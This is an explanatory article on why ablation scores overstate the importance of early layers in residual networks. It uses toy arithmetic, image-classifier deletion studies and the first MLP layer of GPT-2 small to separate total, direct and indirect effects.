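# Why Ablation Overstates the Importance of Early Layers in Residual Networks

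## What removing a layer measures when all layers share one running sum

Ablation is a standard way to find out how much a part of a neural network matters. A researcher disables the part while the trained network runs and takes the drop in performance as a measure of its importance. Engineers use these scores to decide which layers they can cut to make a model smaller. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, use them to find the parts that carry out a particular task.

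Most large networks today are residual networks, in which each layer reads from a running sum and adds its output to it. Disabling an early layer changes the input of every layer after it, so the drop in performance also includes the effect of that change on the later layers' outputs. An early layer can therefore get a higher ablation score than a late one even when both add the same amount to the output. In a very small network, we can calculate this excess exactly with a few lines of arithmetic.

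### Layers that add to a shared sum

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vector through a series of layers. In a plain network each layer's output replaces the vector it received. In a residual network the layer adds its output to that vector instead:

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

Here h_(l-1) is the vector that reaches layer l, f_l is the layer's own computation, and h_l is the vector that goes on to the next layer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, analysed this form in image-recognition networks and applied the rule repeatedly, which gives the final state as a sum:

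h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + … + f_L(h_(L-1))

Ignoring nonlinear steps, the final state of a plain network is the input multiplied by each layer's weight matrix in turn. In a residual network, the final state is the input plus one term from each layer, and each term depends on the earlier ones. For example, layer 3's term is computed from h_2, the running sum after layer 2, which already contains the outputs of layers 1 and 2.

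Transformers, the design behind current language models, have the same structure. The model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which starts a running sum for that position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs all add their results to the stream, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls anything that does so a "component".

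A normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, and again after the last layer. The unembedding matrix then converts the final state into logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

The stream does no processing of its own. As Elhage and colleagues describe it, whatever a layer adds stays there until some other layer deletes it. The first layer's output is therefore available to every layer above it, while the last layer's output goes only to the unembedding. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) notes that when several layers are ablated at once, removing an earlier layer can change what a later one reads, but removing the later layer cannot change what the earlier one reads.

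### Three ways to take a component out

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. For a whole layer, this is the same as skipping it, because h_l then equals h_(l-1). But zero may not be a neutral value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary for the model. For example, if a component writes roughly the same large vector on every input, later layers were trained with that vector present.

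Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over some set of inputs, which keeps what those inputs have in common and drops what is specific to the current one. Resample ablation uses the component's output on an unrelated input, so the value is realistic but the content is wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer values from a real run on another prompt, partly because these tend to keep the model closer to its usual states than zeros or averages do.

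Whichever value the researcher inserts, every later component then runs on the altered stream and reacts to the change, which causes most of the trouble.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal statistics handles this situation by distinguishing total, direct and indirect effects. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin that also affects the disease. The drug's total effect includes the effect of the change in aspirin use. The direct effect is what the drug would do if each patient took the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect is what would happen if each patient went without the drug but took the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it.

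McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, carried this framework over to language models, where the later components play the part of the aspirin. Write a for a component's normal output and a′ for its replacement. Write m for the normal outputs of all later components, and m′ for the outputs they produce once the ablation has changed their input. If Y is the quantity of interest, such as the logit of one token, then:

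- Total effect = Y(a′, m′) − Y(a, m)
- Direct effect = Y(a′, m) − Y(a, m)
- Indirect effect = Y(a, m′) − Y(a, m)

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, a researcher records the later components' outputs in a normal run and restores them in the ablated run. The shortcut for logits is to multiply the component's output by the unembedding matrix. Because the final stream is a sum, this gives the component's share of each logit, provided the scale factor in the last normalisation stays at its normal value. McGrath and colleagues show that under zero ablation this share matches the direct effect, apart from the sign.

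The two procedures can look alike in practice. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both. One experiment rescales each component's direct contribution to the logits, and another multiplies the component's output by zero before it enters the stream. Only the second also removes the component's influence on later layers.

### Three blocks that write the same amount

Let the stream be a single number, starting at 1. Three blocks each multiply the number they read by a constant and add the result to the stream. The constants are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

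Block 1 reads 1 and adds 1, which brings the stream to 2. Block 2 reads 2 and adds half of it, which is 1, so the stream reaches 3. Block 3 reads 3 and adds a third of it, which is also 1. The output is 4, the sum of the input and three equal contributions.

Now zero-ablate block 1. The stream is still 1 when it reaches block 2, which writes 0.5. Block 3 then reads 1.5 and also writes 0.5. The output is 2, a drop of 2. Half of that drop is the 1 that block 1 no longer writes, and the other half is the 0.5 that has gone missing from each of the later blocks. The same procedure for the other blocks gives these figures:

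| Block | Multiplier | Amount written | Output without it | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2.67 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

By the usual reading of ablation scores, block 1 is twice as important as block 3, although the two wrote exactly the same amount.

The general rule follows quickly. A block with multiplier c_j turns a stream of h into (1 + c_j) × h. If the stream arrives short by some amount, it therefore leaves short by (1 + c_j) times that amount. Ablating block i creates a shortfall equal to what block i wrote, and every later block multiplies the shortfall in turn. With L blocks in all:

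drop in output = (amount block i wrote) × (1 + c_(i+1)) × (1 + c_(i+2)) × … × (1 + c_L)

A block's inflation factor is the product over later blocks. It is 3/2 × 4/3 = 2 for block 1 and 4/3 for block 2. No block follows block 3, so its factor is 1 and its score equals its contribution.

The three drops add up to 4.33, but the blocks wrote only 3 in total, and removing all three at once lowers the output by 3. Adding the separate drops counts some of the signal more than once, because anything that passed through two blocks disappears when either is missing. Total effects are therefore not shares of the output. Here the direct effects are, since each is 1 and they add up to 3.

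The gap widens in deeper networks. If the pattern continues with multipliers 1/4, 1/5 and so on, every block still writes exactly 1, but the ablation score of block i out of L is (L + 1)/(i + 1). In a stack of 32 such blocks, the first block's score is 16.5 and the last block's is 1.

All of this depends on the multipliers being positive. If the third one is −1/2 instead of 1/3, block 3 reads 3 and writes −1.5, for an output of 1.5. Without block 1, it reads 1.5 and writes −0.75, for an output of 0.75. Block 1 wrote 1, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.75, because the later blocks multiply its contribution by 3/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If the third multiplier were −1, block 3 would reduce the sum to zero, and ablating either of the other blocks would make no difference.

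Real transformers may well contain such components. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by reading what earlier layers wrote and adding its negative. McGrath and colleagues use an even smaller toy model, in which one later component responds to an earlier one, to show two ways a total effect can vanish. The later component either always erases what the earlier one wrote, or normally writes nothing and supplies the missing value only when the earlier one is gone. The second case is self-repair, which no fixed multiplier on the stream can imitate.

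A real stream also has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the multipliers become matrices. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product of these matrices can shrink, rotate or cancel a change as well as amplify it. Ablation therefore tends to inflate the importance of early layers when later layers mostly build on their input, which the residual form does not guarantee.

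### When the effects do not add up

In the table, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. This holds for effects on the final stream in any residual network, no matter how nonlinear its layers are, because the final stream is the sum of the components' outputs. It may not hold for effects on the quantities that researchers usually report, such as accuracy.

Suppose the three-block network is correct when its output is at least 2.5. If we ablate block 1 but hold the later blocks at their normal outputs, the network outputs 3, which is still correct. It also outputs 3 if we restore block 1 and give the later blocks the outputs they had under ablation. If we ablate block 1 and let the later blocks react, the output is 2, which is wrong. The direct and indirect effects on accuracy are therefore both zero, while the total effect is the loss of the correct answer.

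Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here, the reverse change is keeping block 1 out and returning the later blocks to their normal outputs, which turns a wrong answer into a right one. The formula reduces to a plain sum in linear systems and on the final stream of a residual network. But when an experiment measures accuracy, subtracting the direct effect from the total effect does not generally give the indirect effect as defined above.

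### Missing information and unfamiliar inputs

Ablating an early layer does up to three kinds of damage at once. It removes the layer's own contribution to the output. It also removes information that later layers would have used. Finally, it may give later layers a residual stream unlike any that occurred in training, which makes their outputs worse.

Removing a block from the three-block network causes only the lost contribution and the lost information. No input is unfamiliar to the remaining blocks, because they follow a rule that works equally well for every number. For example, when block 2 reads 1 instead of 2, it writes 0.5, which is the correct response to 1.

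To add the missing kind of damage, suppose block 3 only received values between 2 and 4 during training. It writes a third of what it reads inside that range and happens to write −1 outside it. The normal run and the scores of blocks 2 and 3 stay the same. But ablating block 1 sends 1.5 into block 3, and the output falls to 0.5. Of the total drop of 3.5, 1 comes from the lost contribution, 1 from the lost information, and 1.5 from block 3's response to an input outside its training range. This last part is unrelated to anything block 1 computed in the normal run.

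Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that the inserted value may conflict with what the untouched components still convey about the input. This conflict can produce later activations that never occurred in training, so the model was never trained to behave sensibly on them. Li and Janson class this under spoofing, which is damage caused by the content of the replacement value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) offers the intuition that zero ablation is harsh because all components share one stream, so zeroing a component irrelevant to the task could disrupt later components that are relevant. Mean ablation should do this less, and in that paper's experiments, the researchers did have to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to maintain good performance.

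Measuring the direct effect does not show how much of the damage comes from lost information and how much from unfamiliar inputs, because both act through later components and so count as indirect effects. Rushing and Nanda's term "downstream breakage" does not separate them either, since it covers later components performing worse after an ablation for any reason. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that a variety of common interventions push a model's internal states away from their natural distribution. Sometimes this does not affect the conclusion a researcher wants to draw, and sometimes it triggers otherwise dormant behaviour, but they had no general method for telling which. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives one reason this is hard, which is that a method cannot be checked on a real network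 when nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

What to count also depends on how the score will be used. Someone who plans to delete a layer and ship the model without further training wants the total effect, including damage from unfamiliar inputs, because users will experience all of it. Someone who wants to know where the network performs a computation should separate that damage from the effect of losing information. The lost information is arguably part of an early layer's importance, since later layers depended on it, but it is much harder to justify counting the damage from unfamiliar inputs.

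An experiment on image classifiers comes fairly close to separating the two. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) treated mean ablation of a block as a disturbance added to the stream. They compared it with a control that leaves the block's output in place and adds a disturbance of the same size at the same point, with its coordinates shuffled. The shuffled disturbance bears no relation to what the block computed, so if it does as much harm as the real ablation, the harm gives little evidence that the block's content mattered.

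In the smallest version of MambaVision, which combines attention with a recurrent alternative called Mamba, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The control, which shuffles the disturbance across coordinates, came within about 0.05 points of the real ablation when averaged over blocks. In DeiT-Small, which uses attention only, the average drop from ablation was 2.1 points, and in some layers ablation lowered accuracy clearly more than the control did, by up to 4.2 points. But in DeiT-Small's first layer, ablation lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, while the control lowered it by 10.1. Part of that 10.1 may be an artefact of the control, because shuffling can move large values into coordinates that are normally small. Even so, an early position can evidently be far more sensitive to a strange input than to the loss of its layer's output.

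Sensitivity is also not always highest in the early layers. Among the MambaVision blocks that Kousar and Zia tested, the attention blocks, which come last within each stage, were several times more sensitive to removal than the Mamba blocks. The blocks also compensated for one another in a way that the three-block example cannot reproduce. Removing all six attention blocks together produced a score about seven times the sum of their separate scores, whereas removing every block in the example produces a score lower than the sum of the separate scores.

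## Deleting blocks from image-recognition networks

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) reports the best-known deletion experiment on residual networks. The researchers removed blocks from trained networks that classify photographs and measured how many more test images the networks then got wrong. The experiment came a year before the first transformer, and its results may not carry over to language models, but it is a useful first case because early blocks hardly stood out.

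The main network had 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks, each with its own skip connection. Veit and colleagues trained it in the standard way on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG, a plain network without skip connections, and gave all its layers the same width so that they could remove any one. They also ran the test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using a 200-layer residual network with 66 blocks.

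Deleting a block meant removing its computation but keeping its skip connection, so that the block passed on exactly what it received. This is zero ablation of a whole block, so the resulting rise in error is a total effect.

Removing any one layer from VGG raised its error to about 90%, which is chance level. Removing most blocks from the residual network made no noticeable difference. Removing a downsampling block, which shrinks the height and width of the image representation, did modest damage. The ImageNet network behaved similarly, with somewhat larger losses at downsampling blocks. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) describes the 110-layer design as three stages of 18 blocks, so its downsampling blocks come a third and two thirds of the way up. The highest ablation scores were therefore in the middle of the network.

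The VGG result is an extreme case of damage through later layers. In a plain network, only the last layer writes directly to the output. If we delete an earlier layer but hold the later ones at their normal outputs, the network's output doesn't change, so the direct effect is zero and the total effect is entirely indirect. Deleting a layer also gives the later layers a kind of input that didn't occur in training.

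A score at chance after deletion is thus weak evidence about what a VGG layer learned. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) intervened more gently by resetting one layer's weights to their random values from before training. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the lower layers were sensitive to this and the upper layers tolerated it. So an upper layer can look indispensable when deleted even though the network barely needs what that layer learned.

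### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues explained the contrast by writing out the residual formula in full. With two blocks, the output is

y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))

At each block, the signal can go through the computation or skip it, so a network with n blocks has 2^n paths from input to output. This is called the unravelled view. Deleting a block removes the half of the paths that go through it. VGG has a single path, and deleting any layer breaks it. On this view, a residual network resembles an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, and an ensemble can lose some members without much harm.

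We can use the same count to compare early and late blocks. A path through block i has a free choice at each of the other n − 1 blocks, so 2^(n−1) paths go through block i, whatever i is. A path that goes through block i and then skips everything after it has a free choice only at the i − 1 earlier blocks, and there are 2^(i−1) such paths. The share of block i's paths that also go through a later block is therefore

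1 − 2^(i−1) / 2^(n−1) = 1 − 2^−(n−i)

In a network with 12 residual blocks, 2,048 paths run through each block. The share of those paths that also run through a later block is 99.95% for block 1 (all but one path), 98.4% for block 6, 50% for block 11 and zero for block 12. Path counting therefore predicts that early blocks act almost entirely through later blocks. It does not predict that early blocks matter more, because deleting any block removes the same number of paths.

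Blocks can differ in importance only if some paths contribute more than others. In the three-block network from the previous section, with multipliers 1, 1/2 and 1/3, each path contributes the product of the multipliers along it. The path that skips every block contributes 1, and the contributions of all eight paths add up to the output of 4.

| Block | Paths through it | Their sum | Paths on which it comes last | Their sum |
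|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The first sum is the size of the total effect, and the second is the size of the direct effect. Block 1 gets the highest ablation score because it has the largest multiplier, which makes its four paths larger.

If all three multipliers are 1/2, the blocks write 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125, but deleting any one of them lowers the output by 1.125. Block 1's ablation score is 2.25 times what it wrote, while block 3's score equals what it wrote. Flat scores like those Veit and colleagues found can therefore occur even when ablation substantially inflates the scores of early blocks.

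### What the count leaves out

Real blocks are nonlinear, so f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)) does not split into one term per path. *On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) derives a series expansion with a term for every pair of blocks. In each of these terms, a linear approximation of the later block acts on the earlier block's output, which is not the same as running one block after the other. Dherin and Munn also point out that the paths share weights, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble.

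In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far the path picture describes trained networks. They took two ImageNet networks, with 8 and 16 blocks, and ran every possible combination of block deletions, for a total of 256 versions of the first and 65,536 of the second. If each version's output were a separate contribution, some simple sum or average of the outputs should recover the full network's output. For the smaller network, the average matched the full network's predicted class on only 0.6% of images.

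They then calculated an exact decomposition, which assigns to each group of blocks the part of the output that appears only when all of them are active. In the three-block example, these parts are the path products. Groups of five blocks accounted for the largest share of the total squared size in the 8-block network, and groups of ten did in the 16-block network. Groups of up to three blocks accounted for only about 14% in the 8-block network. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that paths depend little on each other.

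The ensemble view also doesn't fully explain why networks tolerate deletions. Half the paths survive a deletion, but each later block receives a single sum of the paths leading to it, and the deletion changes that sum. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that the blocks within a stage all work on the same features, with the first block making a rough estimate and the others refining it. On this view, if one block is missing, the next receives a slightly worse version of its usual input. A downsampling block starts a new set of features, so removing it should hurt more, as it did.

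### Deleting and reordering many blocks

Veit and colleagues then deleted several random blocks at once. Error rose smoothly with the number deleted. It was about 6% for the intact network and around 20% with 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, and performance was very poor with 20 deleted. They also swapped random pairs of blocks of matching size, leaving the downsampling blocks in place. This puts some late computations before early ones and creates paths that did not exist in training. Error again rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original.

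They took the smooth increase as a sign of ensemble-like behaviour. Greff and colleagues' account predicts much the same result, since blocks of matching size mostly belong to the same stage and so work on the same features. The experiments don't really distinguish between the two explanations.

Blocks with near-zero scores individually don't necessarily have a near-zero score as a group. In *Searching for Task-Specific Vision Paths* (2026), skipping block 28 alone in the image-processing half of a vision-language model lowered accuracy by 0.14 points. Also skipping other blocks that had looked safe individually increased the drop to 0.95 points for two blocks, 2.97 for three and 3.72 for four. A block's score with everything else intact may not hold once other blocks are missing.

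In the smallest MambaVision model, Kousar and Zia removed every possible pair of the 12 blocks they studied. For nine of the 66 pairs, removing both blocks did significantly more harm than the sum of the harm from removing each alone, and seven of those nine pairs were direct neighbours. For three of the four strongest pairs, meaningless disturbances of the same size compounded almost as much when they were aligned with each other, so the pattern may not mean that neighbours cover for each other.

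### Why the early blocks did not stand out

Veit and colleagues measured only total effects, so nobody can tell from their results how much ablation inflated the early blocks' scores. Early blocks could have scored so low for a few reasons.

Each block in a very deep residual network changes the stream only a little. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced residual networks, reported that individual layers modify the signal less in deeper networks. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, traced part of this to batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside each block. At the start of training, this step shrinks the block's output relative to the skip connection by a factor of roughly the square root of the network's depth.

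Accuracy may not reveal inflation when each block's contribution is small. Suppose each of 54 blocks adds 2% to a one-number stream. The first block's contribution grows by a factor of 1.02^53, or about 2.9, before reaching the output, so its ablation score is nearly three times what it added. But deleting the block lowers the output by only about 2%, which will rarely change a classification.

A second reason is that other layers may have performed the function that makes early layers important. Jastrzębski and colleagues repeated the single-block deletions on the 110-layer design and on networks without the convolutions that change the stream's size between stages. In the 110-layer network, performance again dropped only mildly. In the networks without those convolutions, removing any of the first few blocks, especially the first, was catastrophic, while removing most of the higher blocks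 had little effect. The first few blocks also changed the stream far more than the higher blocks did, with outputs up to twice the size of their input.

They think some layers have to build new features and the rest can refine them. In the 110-layer network, the initial convolution and the two size-changing convolutions can build many of the new features. Veit and colleagues deleted none of these. They removed only the computation inside blocks and kept the downsampling shortcuts, so every path still went through the layers that the rest of the network depended on most. The flat profile is therefore partly a result of what they chose to count as a block.

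Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, had already run single-layer deletions on 50-layer highway networks, close relatives of residual networks that use learned gates to control how much each layer changes its input. Early layers also mattered most in these networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, disabling any one of the early layers raised error significantly, while disabling most later layers raised it much less. Most of the change in the network's internal state also happened in roughly the first 15 layers, so the early layers' high scores probably partly reflect real computation.

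Later papers disagree about what the 2016 results showed. Greff and colleagues say the drops were larger for early layers and for layers that change dimensions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which applied the deletion test to language models, credits Veit and colleagues with finding that the first layer is exceptionally important. Veit and colleagues themselves report a noticeable change only at the downsampling blocks.

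### Short paths

In the last part of the 2016 study, Veit and colleagues measured gradients, the signals that run backwards from the output during training and are used to adjust each weight. They sent gradients back along single paths that went through the computation of k randomly chosen blocks and followed the skip connection in every other block. They took 1,000 measurements for each k. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially as k increased.

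Over 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 of the 54 blocks. Veit and colleagues multiplied the number of paths of each length by their typical gradient and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. To check this, they trained a network from scratch with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that most active paths were short. Its error of 5.96% was not significantly different from the full model's 6.10%.

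This helps explain why deletions did so little damage. Deleting one of n blocks leaves a fraction 1 − k/n of the paths that go through k blocks. Among the paths that carry most of the gradient, 91% survive for k = 5 and 69% for k = 17, compared with half of all paths.

Counting paths doesn't give early blocks any special status, though. The number of k-block paths through a given block is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 blocks, which is the same at every depth. A short path through a block isn't necessarily a direct effect of that block either, since about 95% of the five-block paths through block 27, in the middle of the network, also go through a later block. The gradient measurements concern how the network learns, and a path that carries little gradient back to the input might still contribute to the prediction.

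### Vision models since 2016

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti, Veit and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that vision transformers also tolerate the removal of almost any single layer. More recent results vary more between models. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removed blocks starting with those that least changed the direction of the residual stream. DINOv2, which has 40 blocks, kept 98.4% of its ImageNet accuracy after losing ten. ViT-Base, which has 12, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy after one block was removed and fell from 80.3% to 3.3% after four.

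Training, as well as depth, affects how many blocks a network can lose before it collapses. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base, and therefore the same 4,096 paths, but it tolerated roughly twice as many removals. The two networks differ only in how they were trained.

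## The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small

The first MLP in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, stands out far more than any block in Veit and colleagues' image networks. Researchers number the layers from zero, so they call it MLP0. Removing MLP0 greatly reduces performance on many tasks. Later layers probably get each token's identity from MLP0's output, which would explain why nearly everything they do gets worse without it.

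### Choosing between two names

The best-known result on MLP0 was a side finding of *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. A model can solve it by listing the names so far, dropping any that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains.

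Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated name.

They knocked out components by mean ablation, averaging over prompts that followed the same template but contained three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. These averages preserve the sentence's grammar and the positions of the names, but not which names they are or whether one is repeated.

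Knocking out MLP0 reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model favoured the wrong name, while knocking out any other single MLP had little effect. Knocking out all eleven other MLPs at once brought the logit difference to −1.1, which makes the wrong name about three times as probable as the right one. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of knocking out MLP0 alone as similar. If these results measured importance, MLP0 would matter about as much as the other eleven MLPs combined.

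The reversed sign is odd, because the logit difference should be near zero if the later layers could no longer tell the two names apart at all. Perhaps the model still copies names from the prompt but no longer detects the repetition, so the name that occurs twice gets more support. Or the ablation may give the later layers a false signal, because the stream still contains the real name's embedding (the vector that the token started with) alongside MLP0's output for an average name. A false signal can reverse the sign. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues left the MLPs alone and changed the output of four heads in layers 7 and 8 to point to the wrong position for the repeated name, and the logit difference fell to −0.99.

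The knockout figures don't distinguish between these explanations. Li and Janson later used the same task to test a replacement value designed to give less misleading results.

### Path patching

A knockout measures the total effect. (Wang and colleagues label it the indirect effect in their appendix on MLPs, but nothing in the procedure takes out the direct part.) To find out which routes an effect takes, they developed path patching. It needs a sender, one or more receivers, and two prompts that differ only in their names. The procedure uses four runs of the model:

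1. Run the model on the new prompt and record every component's output.
2. Do the same on the original prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the new prompt. Hold all other attention heads at their original outputs and let the MLPs and normalisation steps respond. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Insert the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it respond, and compare the logit difference with its usual value.

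In the third run, the change can't travel through other heads, because their outputs are fixed. In the fourth run, the change enters the network only at the receiver. If the receiver is the final state of the stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

We can try this on the three-block network from the first section, with multipliers 1, 1/2 and 1/3 and a normal output of 4. Block 1 is the sender, and we replace its output of 1 with 0. We keep any block between the sender and the receiver at its normal output.

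| Receiver | What changes | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | Only block 1's own contribution is missing | 3 | 1 |
| Block 3 | Block 3 reads 2 instead of 3 and writes 0.67 | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| Block 2 | Block 2 reads 1 and writes 0.5, then block 3 reads 2.5 and writes 0.83 | 3.33 | 0.67 |

The three drops add up to 2, which is block 1's total effect. Path patching has split that effect into the part that goes straight to the output and the parts that enter through each later block. With nonlinear layers, the parts need not add up to the total effect.

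In GPT-2 small, only a few attention heads, all in the final layers, had a large direct effect on the answer. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the remaining name to the output, and two in layers 10 and 11 make that name less likely. Wang and colleagues then used the three copying heads as receivers and traced the signal back to the four heads in layers 7 and 8, and from those to heads as early as layer 0 that detect the repeated name. These early heads do task-specific work even though they have no large direct effect on the answer.

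They also ran the test on the MLPs. Their appendix charts MLP0's direct effect beside its knockout effect but gives no number for it, and the text discusses only the knockout. The model's structure still limits what the direct effect can include. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last position, which here holds the word "to". An MLP processes each position separately, and "to" stays the same when the names change, so MLP0's output there can change only if heads in layer 0 have already moved information about the names to that position. MLP0's output at the names themselves can affect the last position only indirectly, through later attention heads, which path patching holds fixed.

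Subtracting the charted direct effect from the knockout effect does not give the indirect effect, because the knockout inserts an average over many prompts, while path patching inserts the output from a single new prompt. Wang and colleagues also recomputed the MLPs in the third run, so their direct effect for a head includes effects that pass through later MLPs, which the definition in the first section excludes. McGrath and colleagues later measured direct effects in every layer of a larger model.

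### MLP0 as an extended embedding

The usual explanation for MLP0's high score is that MLP0 acts as an extension of the embedding. On this account, it converts each token's initial vector into a more useful form, and later layers read the token's identity mainly from the converted vector.

One reason GPT-2 small needs such a conversion is that it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If the model had no layers, the score for "York" after "New" would be the dot product of the two words' vectors, which is also the score for "New" after "York". A good language model has to give these two continuations very different scores, so some layer has to change the vectors before unembedding.

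In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) define a token's "effective embedding" as MLP0's output when the attention in layer 0 is ablated, so the output depends on that token alone. To justify using the effective embedding, they ran GPT-2 small and subtracted every token's original embedding from the residual stream just after MLP0 had added its output. MLP0 still received the original embedding as input, but later layers did not. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 3.047 to 3.044 over the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 web documents.

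The improvement is tiny, but it matters that the loss didn't rise when the experiment deleted every token's initial vector. By the end of layer 0, the stream must therefore contain, in some other form, the information about each token that later layers use. This doesn't prove that all of that information is in MLP0's output, because one head in layer 0 might also copy some of the token's identity. Wang and colleagues noticed that this head attends strongly to the current token in ordinary web text.

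McDougall and colleagues also found more specific evidence in head 7 of layer 10, one of the two heads that lower the correct name's logit. It attends to earlier words that the model is about to repeat and lowers their logits. When they gave the head a predicted token to match against the effective embeddings of the whole vocabulary, the best match was the same token for 95.72% of tokens. In the name task, the head attends more to the correct name than to the repeated one. When they broke down this difference in attention score by component, MLP0's output at the two names was among the largest contributions. The head therefore distinguishes the names largely by using MLP0's output from ten layers earlier.

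This account is incomplete, however. For the words that mattered most to this head, McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the head's input that lay along the words' effective embeddings. The head's attention to those words fell by a median of 0.09, compared with an average attention of 0.21. When they instead let all the layers below the head process each word without the surrounding text, the median fall was smaller, at 0.06. Layers after MLP0 therefore seem to add to the representation of individual words, and the surrounding text adds something too.

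Even so, the account explains how ablating a single layer can do so much damage. Mean ablation of MLP0 gives every name in the prompt nearly the same converted vector. The heads that detect the repetition and the heads that copy a name both depend on differences between these vectors, so both perform worse, and MLP0's ablation score includes all of their failures.

Some researchers already treat layer 0 as part of the embedding in their methods. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) lists layers 1 to 23 of the 24-layer GPT-2 medium as all of the model's non-embedding layers, although it includes layer 0 for GPT-2 large.

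### Other tasks and further training

An extended embedding should matter for any task that depends on which words are in the prompt. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) tested GPT-2 small on continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. In a typical prompt, three people were born in February, March and April, and the model has to supply the month for a fourth. Lan and colleagues measured the logit difference between the correct next item and the last one given, then mean-ablated each MLP in turn, using averages from prompts with randomly chosen items. The table gives the share of the logit difference lost when each of six of the twelve MLPs was ablated.

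| MLP removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 96.0% | 84.8% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 34.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 18.2% | 9.3% |
| 9 | 71.3% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| 11 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 19.5% |

MLP0 and MLP9 have the two highest scores on all three tasks. An early position is not enough to produce a high score. MLPs 1 to 3 also have most of the network after them, but on numerals and months they all score lower than MLP11, which has no layers after it. MLP0's score must therefore depend heavily on what it writes, as well as on how many layers can read it.

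Ablating an attention head in layer 0 doesn't always have a large effect either. When Lan and colleagues removed head 1, the logit difference fell by 91.9% on number words but only 4.6% on numerals.

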